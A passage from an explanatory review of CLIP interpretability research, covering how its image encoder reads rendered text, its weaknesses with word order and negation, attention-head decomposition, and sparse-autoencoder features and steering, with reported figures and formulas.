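Tests with photographs can only cover words for things a camera can capture. In *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders* (2024), Vennam, Singh and colleagues instead used sentences that express a positive or negative opinion. They rendered the sentences as images in 12 fonts, ran them through the image encoders of two CLIP models and trained linear classifiers, or probes, to predict the sentiment from the embeddings. They trained each probe on one font and tested it on all the others.

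Probes trained on one of three plain fonts (Roboto, Source Code Pro and Times New Roman) and tested on another had F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.78. F1 combines precision and recall, and guessing gives about 0.5 here. Scores fell to about 0.6 with some handwritten fonts. Because the probes work across fonts, they can't be relying only on the exact shapes of the letters.

The probe could still be relying on particular strings that are common in positive or negative sentences. To check this, Vennam and colleagues replaced each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of nine turns "good" into "pxxm". Each word still corresponds to a single string, so a probe that only memorised strings should do about as well as before. Probes trained and tested on the ciphered sentences scored only about 0.6, so the encoder must contribute some knowledge of real words. That knowledge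 may not go beyond single words, because a probe could score well by recognising "awful" and "brilliant" without using how the rest of the sentence changes their meaning.

The team also measured how closely the similarities between 1,000 captions in CLIP match those in Llama 3, a language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, one CLIP model's image encoder scored 0.24 with captions in Times New Roman, and its text encoder scored 0.23 with the same captions as typed text. The image encoder scored 0.04 when the letters were jumbled. Vennam and colleagues conclude that the image encoder preserves relations of meaning nearly as well as the text encoder. But matching the text encoder is not a demanding standard, because the text encoder also scored low.

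### Separating spelling from sight

Materzyńska and colleagues also looked for the part of CLIP's embedding that holds spelling. Each of their training examples had five elements: an ImageNet photograph, its category name, an image of a random string, the same string as typed text, and the photograph with the string written over it. Half of the strings were English words and half were nonsense.

They then trained a matrix W that reduces CLIP's 512-number embeddings to a smaller set of numbers. One version should keep the spelling and discard the rest, and the other should do the opposite. With the six comparison terms in two groups, the objectives are:

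$$L_{\text{spell}} = L_{\text{writing}} - L_{\text{scene}} + \gamma\,\|\mathbb{I} - WW^{\top}\|$$

$$L_{\text{forget}} = L_{\text{scene}} - L_{\text{writing}} + \gamma\,\|\mathbb{I} - WW^{\top}\|$$

$L_{\text{writing}}$ is low when W brings together embeddings that share a string, such as those of the drawn string and the typed one, and $L_{\text{scene}}$ is low when W brings together embeddings that share a subject, such as those of the photograph with and without the string. Both are sums of contrastive losses like the one that trained CLIP. The final models use only some of the terms, because the full sums did not give the best results.

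The last term, with the identity matrix $\mathbb{I}$ and a weight γ of 0.5, pushes the rows of W to have length one and lie at right angles to each other. A square matrix of this kind would only rotate the embeddings, which leaves all their similarities unchanged. One with fewer rows keeps some directions and drops the others, but can't stretch any. So if W isolates spelling, spelling must already be largely separate in CLIP's embeddings.

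Both versions worked on strings that were not in the training set:

| Task | Original CLIP | "Learn to spell" (64 numbers) | "Forget to spell" (256 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a drawn English word to the typed word | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Match a drawn nonsense string to the typed string | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |
| Classify an ImageNet photograph | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |

A 64-number representation matched strings better than the full embedding did, but it lost almost everything needed to recognise objects. The "forget to spell" version lost nearly all ability to match strings and kept most of its accuracy on photographs, so it is also useful as a defence against misleading text. Without the penalty on W, this version's accuracy on photographs fell to 12.9%.

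The separation also held for words in real photographs. In cropped images of signs and other text, a spelling projection with 128 numbers picked the right word from a list of 1,000 67.7% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the full embedding.

These results show that CLIP's embedding stores the letters written over a photograph largely separately from what the photograph shows. They provide less evidence about whether CLIP understands what the letters mean, because the strings were random and unrelated to the photographs' subjects, and half of them were meaningless. Materzyńska and colleagues did not test whether the word "playground" still lies near photographs of playgrounds after either projection.

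When the original CLIP guided an image generator towards a typed prompt, the generator often drew the letters of the prompt as well as the thing it named. With the "forget to spell" projection applied to CLIP, legible words nearly disappeared, but the images still contained textures that looked like writing, closer to Asian scripts than to the Latin alphabet. Removing spelling therefore does not seem to remove everything CLIP has learned about what text looks like.

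### Other languages and scripts

OpenAI filtered CLIP's training data for English, but some text in other languages evidently got through. Goh and colleagues found a "positivity" neuron that responds to "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and also to the Indonesian "Selamat". They found no case in which CLIP linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. CLIP does recognise Arabic, Chinese and Japanese scripts, which activate the neurons for the matching regions. The team wondered whether this difference arose because the data included more text in other Latin-alphabet languages, or because a new language is easier to learn from a few examples when the alphabet is already familiar.

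Later benchmarks provide scores for each language. *MIEB* (Xiao, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a large set of tests for image embeddings, includes pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity of meaning, with the text of each sentence shown as an image. An encoder's score is the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between the human ratings and the similarity of its embeddings for each pair. In English, the best CLIP-type encoder scored 72, while DINOv2, which learned without captions, scored 13.

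Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design Fundamentals of Pixel Text Representation Learning*, compared more encoders on translated versions of one of these tests:

| Encoder | English | French | German | Polish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 56.7 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 23.4 | 14.1 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP (large, 384 pixels) | 66.6 | 54.8 | 55.7 | 41.2 | 36.9 | 15.0 |
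| Vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL | 38.6 | 49.4 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 48.4 | 47.2 |
| Pixel Linguist II | 75.3 | 67.2 | 64.6 | 59.4 | 60.8 | 60.2 |

Polish uses the Latin alphabet, but CLIP's score in Polish is less than half its score in English, so recognizing the alphabet is not enough. SigLIP, a similar encoder, does much better than CLIP in Russian, which suggests that Goh and colleagues' finding about non-Latin scripts doesn't hold for every later encoder. SigLIP is nearly as weak as CLIP in Chinese.

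Sentences that share words also look alike, so an encoder could get part of its score by matching spelling. This is harder when the two sentences are in different languages. CLIP scored 39.1 when both sentences were in Arabic, but only 19.0 when one was in English and the other in Arabic, which is consistent with it mostly matching the look of Arabic words. It scored 45.7 on English paired with German, though these languages have many similar words. English and Turkish have fewer, and CLIP still scored 39.7 on that pair, but some other CLIP-type encoders scored below zero.

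Captions in more languages help only a little. Xiao and colleagues found that a multilingual version of SigLIP averaged 40.3 on the tests outside English, compared with 34.4 for the ordinary version of the same size. The last two encoders in the table were trained differently. Qwen2.5-VL is a language model that accepts images, and its vision encoder scores about as well in Chinese and Russian as in French. Yuan and colleagues built Pixel Linguist II by training that encoder further on ordinary captioned images and on pairs of related texts drawn as images, many of them not in English. Its score of 60.2 in Chinese shows that a vision encoder can learn to relate Chinese sentences by meaning from pixels alone, so CLIP's weakness in Chinese probably comes from its training.

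## Are there units for parts of speech and for abstract ideas?

The neurons that Goh and colleagues found in CLIP's ResNets mostly stand for subjects, such as a person, a region or an emotion. Ghiasi and colleagues, who studied CLIP's vision transformers, reported units for music and death and, more surprisingly, units that respond to "visual characteristics relating to parts of speech", such as prepositions and adjectives. They say that transformers trained only to classify images have no such units. The paper describes five of them and supports each with one optimised image and a few photographs.

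### Finding neurons that produce readable pictures

Ghiasi and colleagues first tried visualising the keys, queries and values, the vectors that attention heads use to decide which patches to draw on and what to copy from them. Optimising an image for one entry of these vectors mostly produced high-frequency noise, especially in deeper layers. The same procedure produced recognisable pictures for feed-forward neurons.

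This difference may have another cause besides the crowding of concepts in the narrower attention vectors. Rotating a head's keys and queries in the same way would leave its attention weights unchanged, so training does little to give any single entry of a key its own meaning. The feed-forward neurons can't be freely rotated in this way, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

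A feed-forward neuron has one activation per patch. If $(f_{l,i})_p$ is the activation of neuron i in layer l at patch p, the main quantity to maximise is the sum over all patches of image x:

$$L_{\text{main}}(x,l,i)=\sum_p (f_{l,i})_p$$

The full objective adds two safeguards against noise:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x \sum_k \big[L_{\text{main}}(a_k(x),l,i)-\lambda\,TV(a_k(x))\big]$$

Each $a_k(x)$ is a copy of the image shifted by up to 32 pixels, recoloured and covered in random noise, so the result can't rely on one exact arrangement of pixels. TV, or total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The paper prints a plus sign before the TV term but describes it as a penalty. The optimisation takes 400 steps, with eight altered copies at each.

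Because the objective adds up the neuron's activation over all patches, it favours images that repeat the neuron's preferred pattern across the frame. An optimised image full of repeated objects is therefore weak evidence that a neuron responds to repetition.

The team paired each optimised image with the ImageNet photographs that activated the neuron most, and often mapped which patches responded. One layer-5 neuron responded strongly to a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road. The map showed that the neuron was responding to the gravel, not the lizard.

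### The five units

| Proposed meaning | Optimised image | Photographs that activate it most | A plainer description |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Before and after" or "step-by-step" (layer 5) | Areas with sharp boundaries | Adjacent pictures of an airport, an iPod taken apart in stages | Several pictures joined by straight edges |
| "From above" | A scene from a high viewpoint | Other scenes from a high viewpoint | Camera angle |
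| Many of the same object | A crowd of people | Repeated objects of different kinds | Repetition |
| Morbidity (layer 10) | Skulls and tombstones | Bloody weapons, zombies, skeletons | Horror imagery |
| Music (layer 10) | A disco ball | Boomboxes, speakers, a record player, a performer | Audio equipment and stages |

Ghiasi and colleagues argue that training on captions explains these units. Captions contain more than nouns, so an encoder that has to match images to them should learn to detect what the adjectives and prepositions describe. There are also far more possible captions than ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so the encoder needs broader categories to organise what it recognises.

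The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The 12 blocks contain 36,864 feed-forward neurons, and the paper does not estimate how many resemble these five. For morbidity and music, it shows seven of the ten photographs with the strongest activations. The team did not test its labels on new images or rendered words, and did not switch the neurons off or raise their activations. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the original paper, repeats the finding about death and music without retesting the units.

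Differences in training data also complicate the comparison with classifiers. The classifiers learned from ImageNet, while CLIP learned from web images that probably include more collages, horror posters and aerial photographs. A classifier might lack a collage neuron because it saw few collages, because no label depended on them, or because it had no captions. Showing that a unit is absent is also harder than finding one, because it requires searching all the neurons.

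### A preposition or a camera angle?

A unit for a part of speech would respond to something the whole category shares. A preposition unit, for example, would have to link "under", "between" and "without". None of the five units does this. The "from above" unit responds to a property of photographs that English can describe with prepositions or with an adjective and a noun, as in "an aerial view", so the part of speech depends on how the caption is worded.

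The units could still represent what these phrases mean, and not just a simpler visual property. One could test this for "before and after" by joining unrelated photographs with the same straight borders. A collage detector would respond to them as strongly as to a room before and after renovation. A unit for sequences would respond more to the renovation, and would keep responding if the stages blended without borders. For now, the sharp boundaries in the optimised image and the unit's position in layer 5 of 12 make the collage reading more likely.

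For "from above", the two readings are closer, because being seen from above depends on camera angle. The main alternative is that the unit detects things people often photograph from above, such as cities or plates of food. Photographing the same objects from several angles would show which it detects. If the unit also responded to an image of the words "aerial view", it would be more than a viewpoint detector. If it didn't, the question would stay open, because the encoder might connect the words to the view only in a later layer.

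One could also raise the unit's activation and check whether images of many different objects move closer to captions with "from above" than to the same captions with "from below". Switching the unit off should then make the encoder worse at choosing between those captions.

Morbidity and music are better candidates for abstract ideas, because the photographs in each group share few shapes or colours. Yet skeletons, zombies and bloody weapons also appear together in horror films and at Halloween. Pictures of a funeral wreath or an obituary page would show whether the morbidity unit responds to death in general, and a pirate flag would show whether it responds to any skull. Pictures of sheet music and a choir would similarly test the music unit. The evidence for abstract ideas is stronger for the emotion neurons in CLIP's ResNets, since several respond to words as well as faces.

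### Directions for nouns and adjectives

*Parts of Speech-Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (Oldfield et al., 2023) looked for parts of speech in the embedding space that CLIP's image and text encoders share. The researchers took words that WordNet lists under only one part of speech: 112,219 nouns, 18,021 adjectives, 7,295 verbs and 3,910 adverbs. They passed each word through the text encoder, then looked for a subspace for each part of speech (here, a set of k directions at right angles to one another) in which its words have large components and all other words have small ones.

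If the columns of $X_i$ are the embeddings of the words in class i, and the columns of W are the k directions, the objective is:

$$W_i=\arg\max_{W^{\top}W=I}\Big\{(1-\lambda)\,\|W^{\top}X_i\|_F^2-\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\|W^{\top}X_j\|_F^2\Big\}$$

The squared norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of all the entries. With λ = 0, the method keeps the directions with the largest components for the chosen class, even if other words also have large components there. With λ = 1, it only avoids the other classes. The team used λ = ½. The solution needs no gradual training, because it consists of the k leading eigenvectors of one matrix:

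$$C_i=(1-\lambda)X_iX_i^{\top}-\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}X_jX_j^{\top}$$

CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere, so the team did this calculation in the flat space that touches the sphere at the average embedding and then mapped the results back.

Oldfield and colleagues visualised the effect with an image generator that works from CLIP embeddings. An artist's name normally produced a mixture of portraits of the artist and pictures in the artist's style. Removing the noun component left the pictures in the artist's style, while removing the adjective component left the portraits. They also projected the embeddings of photographs onto the noun subspace before zero-shot classification. Accuracy rose on 14 of 15 datasets, including ImageNet (from 56.5% to 57.8%), but twelve of the gains were smaller than two percentage points. The subspace kept 500 of the embedding's 512 dimensions, so the result mainly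 shows that removing a few directions helps object recognition.

This work does not show that the vision encoder has units for parts of speech. The researchers supplied the grammatical labels, and the text encoder supplied all the embeddings used to find the directions. Those directions could reflect any difference between the groups of words, such as the fact that many nouns name things a camera can capture and few adverbs do. The results with photographs suggest that part of the separation carries over to images, but there it separates objects from their appearance, not nouns from adjectives. The vision encoder computes its units from pixels, so evidence for one has to start with how the encoder responds to images.

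### Does CLIP use word order, relations and negation?

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, used more than 50,000 cases to test whether CLIP can use grammar to choose between captions. One test pairs an image with two captions that differ only in who does what, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Another swaps attributes between objects. CLIP chose correctly about 60% of the time in both, while guessing would give 50%. A model that treated each caption as a bag of words, ignoring their order, would do almost as well, which suggests that captions taught CLIP little grammar.

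The team also shuffled the words of captions in standard retrieval tests, in which a model has to find the caption that belongs to an image. Most models did only slightly worse. CLIP's training is also a retrieval task, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded that it does little to make the model learn word order. When they trained CLIP further with swapped captions among the wrong answers, its accuracy on relations rose from 63% to 81%. Some of that gain may come from learning which captions sound odd. Garg and Shani (2026) point out in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* that models can use common language patterns to reject wrong captions in benchmarks of this period.

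Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proved how small the incentive is for a simplified loss with one wrong caption per image:

$$L(\bar S)-L(S)\le(\pi+\pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2+e^{-(\Delta-2R)}$$

S is any way of scoring images against captions, and $\bar S$ is a version of S that ignores which attribute goes with which object. The left side is the extra loss from ignoring these pairings. π is the rate at which training supplies a swapped caption as the wrong answer, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ is the rate at which a random caption contains the same objects and attributes. Δ is the margin by which the right caption outscores captions with different words, and R limits how much scores vary between captions with the same words. The last term is tiny when Δ is much larger than 2R. Both rates are close to zero on web data, so a model that ignores word order has almost no extra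 loss.

This weakens the argument that matching captions requires features for prepositions. A phrase such as "from above" can still help match a caption to its photograph, because it describes the whole image and few other captions in the batch will contain it. Training therefore rewards a unit for high viewpoints much as it rewards one for dogs. It rewards representing which of two objects is above the other far less, because the batch will rarely include a caption that reverses them.

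CLIP handles negation even worse. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 79,000 examples. In its multiple-choice questions, a model picks one of four descriptions that say which objects an image does or does not include. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer only named objects that were present, but 3% of the time when it named something absent. Guessing would give 25%. Models often chose sentences that denied an object that was clearly in the image. For example, a model might choose "this image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog, perhaps because the sentence contains the word "dog".

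Larger CLIP models did no better. Training on captions that mention absent objects raised CLIP's overall score on another set of photographs from 39.2% to 54.4%. Ordinary captions rarely mention absent objects. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) cites a count in which only 0.7% of captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, contain a negation word.

### Which encoder loses the information?

These tests compare an image embedding with a text embedding, so a failure could come from either encoder or from the comparison itself.

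Negation is mainly a problem for the text encoder. Pictures without a dog share no particular feature, so we shouldn't expect the vision encoder to have a unit for "no dog". In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their text embeddings alone. With the embeddings of a large CLIP model, it exactly recovered 71.6% of captions such as "a cat yawning", but only 7.8% of captions such as "a cat that is not yawning". For a CLIP model whose text encoder had first learned from ordinary text, the figure for negated captions was 58.4%.

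The text encoder does represent the word "not" internally. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could distinguish captions from their negated versions at least 99% of the time at layer 4, and that the difference was less clear in later layers. This is an easy test, since the classifier may only need to detect a negation word. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that a sentence and its negation still lie close together in the final text features.

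The text encoder also loses relations between objects. Garg and Shani changed one relation in a caption, for example from "on" to "beneath", and tested whether a linear probe could identify the new one. The probe almost always succeeded at the position of the changed word. In the vector that summarises the whole caption, the signal was only 19% as strong as in a simple count of the words, or 52% when captions were cut to a single sentence. Another probe, trained to distinguish captions like "cat on mat" from "mat on cat", was right 57.4% of the time. Garg and Shani did not probe the vision encoder.

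For attributes, much of the problem lies in how CLIP compares image and text embeddings. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, used computer-generated scenes with two objects. A linear probe on the image embedding identified a given object's colour 96% of the time, and a probe on the text embedding was always right. Yet CLIP itself picked the correct caption over one with the colours swapped only 58% of the time on the test scenes. Multiplying the text embeddings by one learned matrix raised this to 95% without changing either encoder.

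The vision encoder therefore represents which colour belongs to which object, at least in simple scenes. Random guessing would score 12%, but a probe on an image encoder trained to ignore these pairings still reached 66%, so the probe's success is less impressive than a comparison with chance suggests. Accuracy with CLIP also fell from about 90% for two objects to about 60% for many.

Left and right are harder to place. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, examined ten encoders trained with captions. They isolated the part of an image's embedding that changes sign when the image is mirrored:

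$$z^-(I)=\tfrac12\big(z(I)-z(FI)\big)$$

Here z(I) is the embedding of image I, and FI is its mirror image. On clean photographs of two objects, a probe on $z^-$ identified which object was on the left 77% to 99% of the time. But when captions were used to choose between a photograph and its mirror image, accuracy was about chance, between 47% and 51%. A search through a million captions found a pair that worked reasonably well for only one of the ten encoders.

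On cluttered photographs, the vision encoder loses the arrangement of the objects when it pools the patches into one final embedding. Probes on that embedding were right 48% to 54% of the time, little better than chance, while a measure computed from the individual patches was right 72% to 75% of the time. A unit for "left of" is therefore more likely to be found among the patches than in the final embedding.

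## Are the concepts held in neurons, attention heads or directions?

Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found that CLIP often identified which of their own photographs were taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks. They found no neuron for the city. They also could not explain the recognition as a combination of neurons, such as "California" plus "city", although they had explained emotions this way. They suggested that the activations hold the information as a direction or as "some other more complex manifold", meaning roughly a curved surface in the space of activations.

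This is only an anecdote, but it shows that a catalogue of neurons can miss things the network can do. Later researchers therefore looked at attention heads and directions as well. Most worked on vision transformers, so their results can suggest an answer to the puzzle but can't settle it for the ResNets that Goh and colleagues studied.

### Splitting the embedding into heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the running total that builds up from block to block to write the embedding as a sum over layers l, heads h and patches i:

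$$M(I)=P z_0^{0}+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}+\sum_{l}P m_l,\qquad c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the vector for patch i as it enters layer l, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that head h gives this patch when it updates the class token, and $W^{l,h}$ is the head's fixed matrix. P is the linear step at the end of the encoder, $z_0^0$ is the class token's starting value, and $m_l$ is what the feed-forward layer adds to the class token. The formula leaves out normalisation steps, which the researchers handled separately. Summing $c_{i,l,h}$ over the patches gives one head's contribution to the embedding, which can be compared with text because it lies in the same space as CLIP's caption embeddings.

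To find out which terms matter, the team replaced them with their averages over many images, which removes whatever varies between images. Averaging all the feed-forward terms reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.3% to 74.1% in a ViT-L/14, a large CLIP-type transformer. Averaging the terms from the attention layers before the last four also made little difference. These tests cover only what each layer adds directly to the embedding. The earlier layers still matter because they compute the inputs to the late heads.

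Gandelsman and colleagues then labelled the 64 heads in the last four layers with an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT and picks the one along whose direction the head's output varies most across images. It subtracts that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, then picks again. Some of the resulting lists have an obvious theme:

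| Head | Role | Two of its first five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geographical location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with four people", "An image of the number 3" |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
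| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| Layer 21, head 7 | No clear role | "A thimble", "Picture taken in Rwanda" |

The counting head may respond to a number whether the picture shows it as a group of people or as a numeral. The list alone can't confirm this, because the text encoder might place the two kinds of description close together regardless of what the head does.

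With each head restricted to 60 descriptions and all other terms averaged, the model still reached 72.8% on ImageNet. This is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems, because the model divides 1,024 dimensions among 16 heads. Each head's output can therefore vary in only about 64 dimensions, and 60 directions nearly span that space however they are labelled. The ChatGPT descriptions also did better than common words or random directions at every list size the team tried, which is more informative.

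Better evidence comes from removing heads. The Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, and CLIP often misjudges a bird that appears on the wrong background. The team averaged out the heads that it had labelled as being about location, then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background:

| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
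|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten at random (best of five tries) | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Those labelled as location | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

In the ViT-L, accuracy on waterbirds over water fell by only one percentage point, so the location heads seem to encode the background and little about the bird. The separation was weaker in the ViT-H, where accuracy on that group fell from 69.8% to 62.3%.

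A head is too large a unit to stand for one place, but it may have a direction for each of many places. For a picture of the Eiffel Tower, the strongest description in one location head was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the tower contributed most to it. This fits OpenAI's first guess about San Francisco. But several heads in the last four layers have place names among their first descriptions, so information about a place is probably spread over more than one head.

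Other heads are hard to label. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some have no coherent role, that the list of descriptions may lack the right one, or that some have a clear role only together with other heads.

### Following a neuron through the later heads

The feed-forward neurons of a transformer are harder to study this way, because they add almost nothing directly to the embedding. Switching them off is not very informative either, since many neurons carry similar information and later layers can compensate for the loss. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured a route between these two: what a neuron writes into the patches, and what the later attention heads then copy into the embedding. For neuron n in layer l, this second-order effect is:

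$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i^{l,n}(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\;P\,W^{l',h}w^{l,n}$$

$p_i^{l,n}$ is the neuron's activation at patch i, and $a_i^{l',h}$ is the weight that a later head gives that patch. The last part, $PW^{l',h}w^{l,n}$, is a fixed vector, the neuron's write direction after it has passed through the head. Bu and Gandelsman later used a closely related formula for CLIP's ResNets.

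In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a smaller, 12-layer CLIP transformer, the effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, just before the heads that contribute most to the embedding. Averaging out this route for all the neurons in layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Averaging the neurons' activations themselves, which should remove every effect they have, reduced it only to 52.3%. In the second case, later layers received the altered activations and could partly compensate for the change.

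Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Restricting each neuron in a layer to moving the embedding along a single direction barely changed accuracy. That direction explained only 48.2% of the variation in a neuron's largest effects, so most of the remaining variation seems to matter little for telling ImageNet's categories apart.

A single direction can still combine several concepts. The team expressed each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings and needed about 128 descriptions per neuron to come close to the original accuracy. The top words for one neuron in layer 9 included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and its top descriptions included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The neuron had its largest effect on images of cars and boats.

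If one neuron serves two concepts, a picture of the first might make CLIP more likely to choose the second. To test this, the team found words that shared important neurons with a wrong answer. A language model wrote captions using those words, and an image generator turned the captions into pictures. CLIP chose "deer" over "dog" for an average of 22.7 out of 100 such pictures of dogs. The average was 0.3 when the words came from random neurons, and 3.3 when they were words close to "deer" in CLIP's text space. In four other pairs of categories, the method produced between 5.3 and 8.0 misclassified pictures per 100. Neurons with several meanings can therefore cause mistakes, though not often.

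Neurons look less tidy here than in the study by Goh and colleagues, who judged most of their sample interpretable. But the two studies examined different architectures and used different tests. Goh and colleagues checked whether a person could find a theme in the images that activated a neuron, whereas the later study used words to describe the neuron's effect on the output. The second-order method leaves out a neuron's effects on other neurons and on which patches the later heads attend to.

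### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

TextSpan can only find directions that someone has already described. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the encoder's activity, without any words. If v is an activation vector, the simplest version computes:

$$\phi(v)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\phi(v)+b$$

$$L(v)=\|v-\hat v\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|\phi(v)\|_1$$

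The vector φ(v) has one entry per sparse feature, and usually has many more entries than v. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature's direction, and the reconstruction $\hat v$ is the sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their activations. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the K largest activations.

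The loss has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that images contain only a few concepts at a time, so that the most efficient way to rebuild an activation from a few directions is to have one direction per concept.

### How pure are the features?

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained autoencoders on the class token at several depths of a large CLIP transformer. To measure purity, they took every pair of images in a collection, computed how similar the two images are according to DINOv2, and averaged these similarities, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit:

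$$MS_k=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

Here $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images n and m, and $\tilde a_n$ is the unit's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs, but a unit that is usually silent could not then reach the high scores it reports.)

The best ordinary neuron scored 0.01 in every layer. In autoencoders with no more features than the layer had neurons, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.84 in most layers, depending on the type of autoencoder. About 90% of the features in one autoencoder of the same width as the layer scored higher than the original neurons, so the improvement doesn't depend on having more units. With 64 times as many features, the best score was 1.00.

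The measure also usually matched human judgments. In 1,000 comparisons, 71 online workers saw the top 16 images for each of two units and chose the set that seemed more focused on one thing. The majority choice matched the scores 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the two scores were far apart.

The gap between 0.01 and 1.00 exaggerates the difference, though. An ordinary neuron in these layers activates at least slightly on almost every image, so after rescaling most images get a moderate weight. Its score then stays close to the average similarity of random images, even if its strongest images all show parrots. A score of 1.00 requires images with nearly identical DINOv2 embeddings, and a feature could reach it by firing only for near-duplicates.

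The "neurons" in this comparison are also entries of the running total that passes between blocks. They are not the feed-forward neurons that Ghiasi and colleagues visualised, so the study shows only that sparse features are purer than one kind of neuron.

Purer features also capture less of the variation in CLIP's activations. With 20 active features per image, the autoencoder reproduced 66.8% of it. Allowing 50 raised this to 74.9% but made the features less pure, while allowing only one reduced it to 31.3%. A catalogue of such features can omit concepts that lie in the variation the autoencoder did not reproduce, much as the catalogue of neurons omitted San Francisco.

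### What happens when someone turns a feature up or down

Pach and colleagues also inserted an autoencoder into LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP's vision encoder. They gave it a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the activation of a feature for pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about them. Lowering the activations of features for knives and laptops made LLaVA leave those objects out of its descriptions, but it still described the rest of the picture.

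In a larger test, the team raised 1,000 features one at a time and asked LLaVA for a single word each time. The word's similarity to the feature's top images, measured with CLIP, rose from 0.212 to 0.259 on average. A random image and category name score about 0.185 and a correct pair about 0.283, so the typical feature had a clear effect in the expected direction.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues ran a more systematic test on CLIP itself in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They set one feature to a very high value on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score is the sum of the squares of these changes. If steering moves all the probability evenly onto n words, the score is about 1/n, so their threshold of 0.10 corresponds to about ten words. In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features passed this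 threshold. A feature for dragons moved all the probability to "dragon", while one labelled "apache" spread it over helicopter-related words such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

In samples of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, the features reached about 550 words and the neurons about 50. But there were 64 times as many features as neurons, and a similar share of each was steerable, so the advantage comes from the size of the dictionary, not from individual features being easier to steer. The score also can't be used to distinguish pure features from mixed ones, since a feature that equally promotes "carrot" and "organization" scores as well as one that promotes two kinds of carrot.

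The team also removed features. On celebrity portraits, removing features for blond hair raised gender-classification accuracy in the worst-performing group from 77.8% to 81.1%. On Waterbirds, removing background features raised worst-group accuracy only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when the team accepted small losses in other groups. Gandelsman and colleagues had gained 25 points in their ViT-L and 12 in their ViT-B/16 by removing whole heads. The models and set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that a property as diffuse as a background may be easier to remove through a few heads than through selected sparse features. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Steering the class token with an autoencoder trained on each dataset raised a large CLIP model's accuracy on all three datasets tested.

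### Which features CLIP relies on

A feature can be easy to recognise and still have little influence on CLIP's answers. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, estimated the influence of each feature on each match between an image and a text. If y is the similarity score and $a_j$ the activation of feature j, its influence is approximately:

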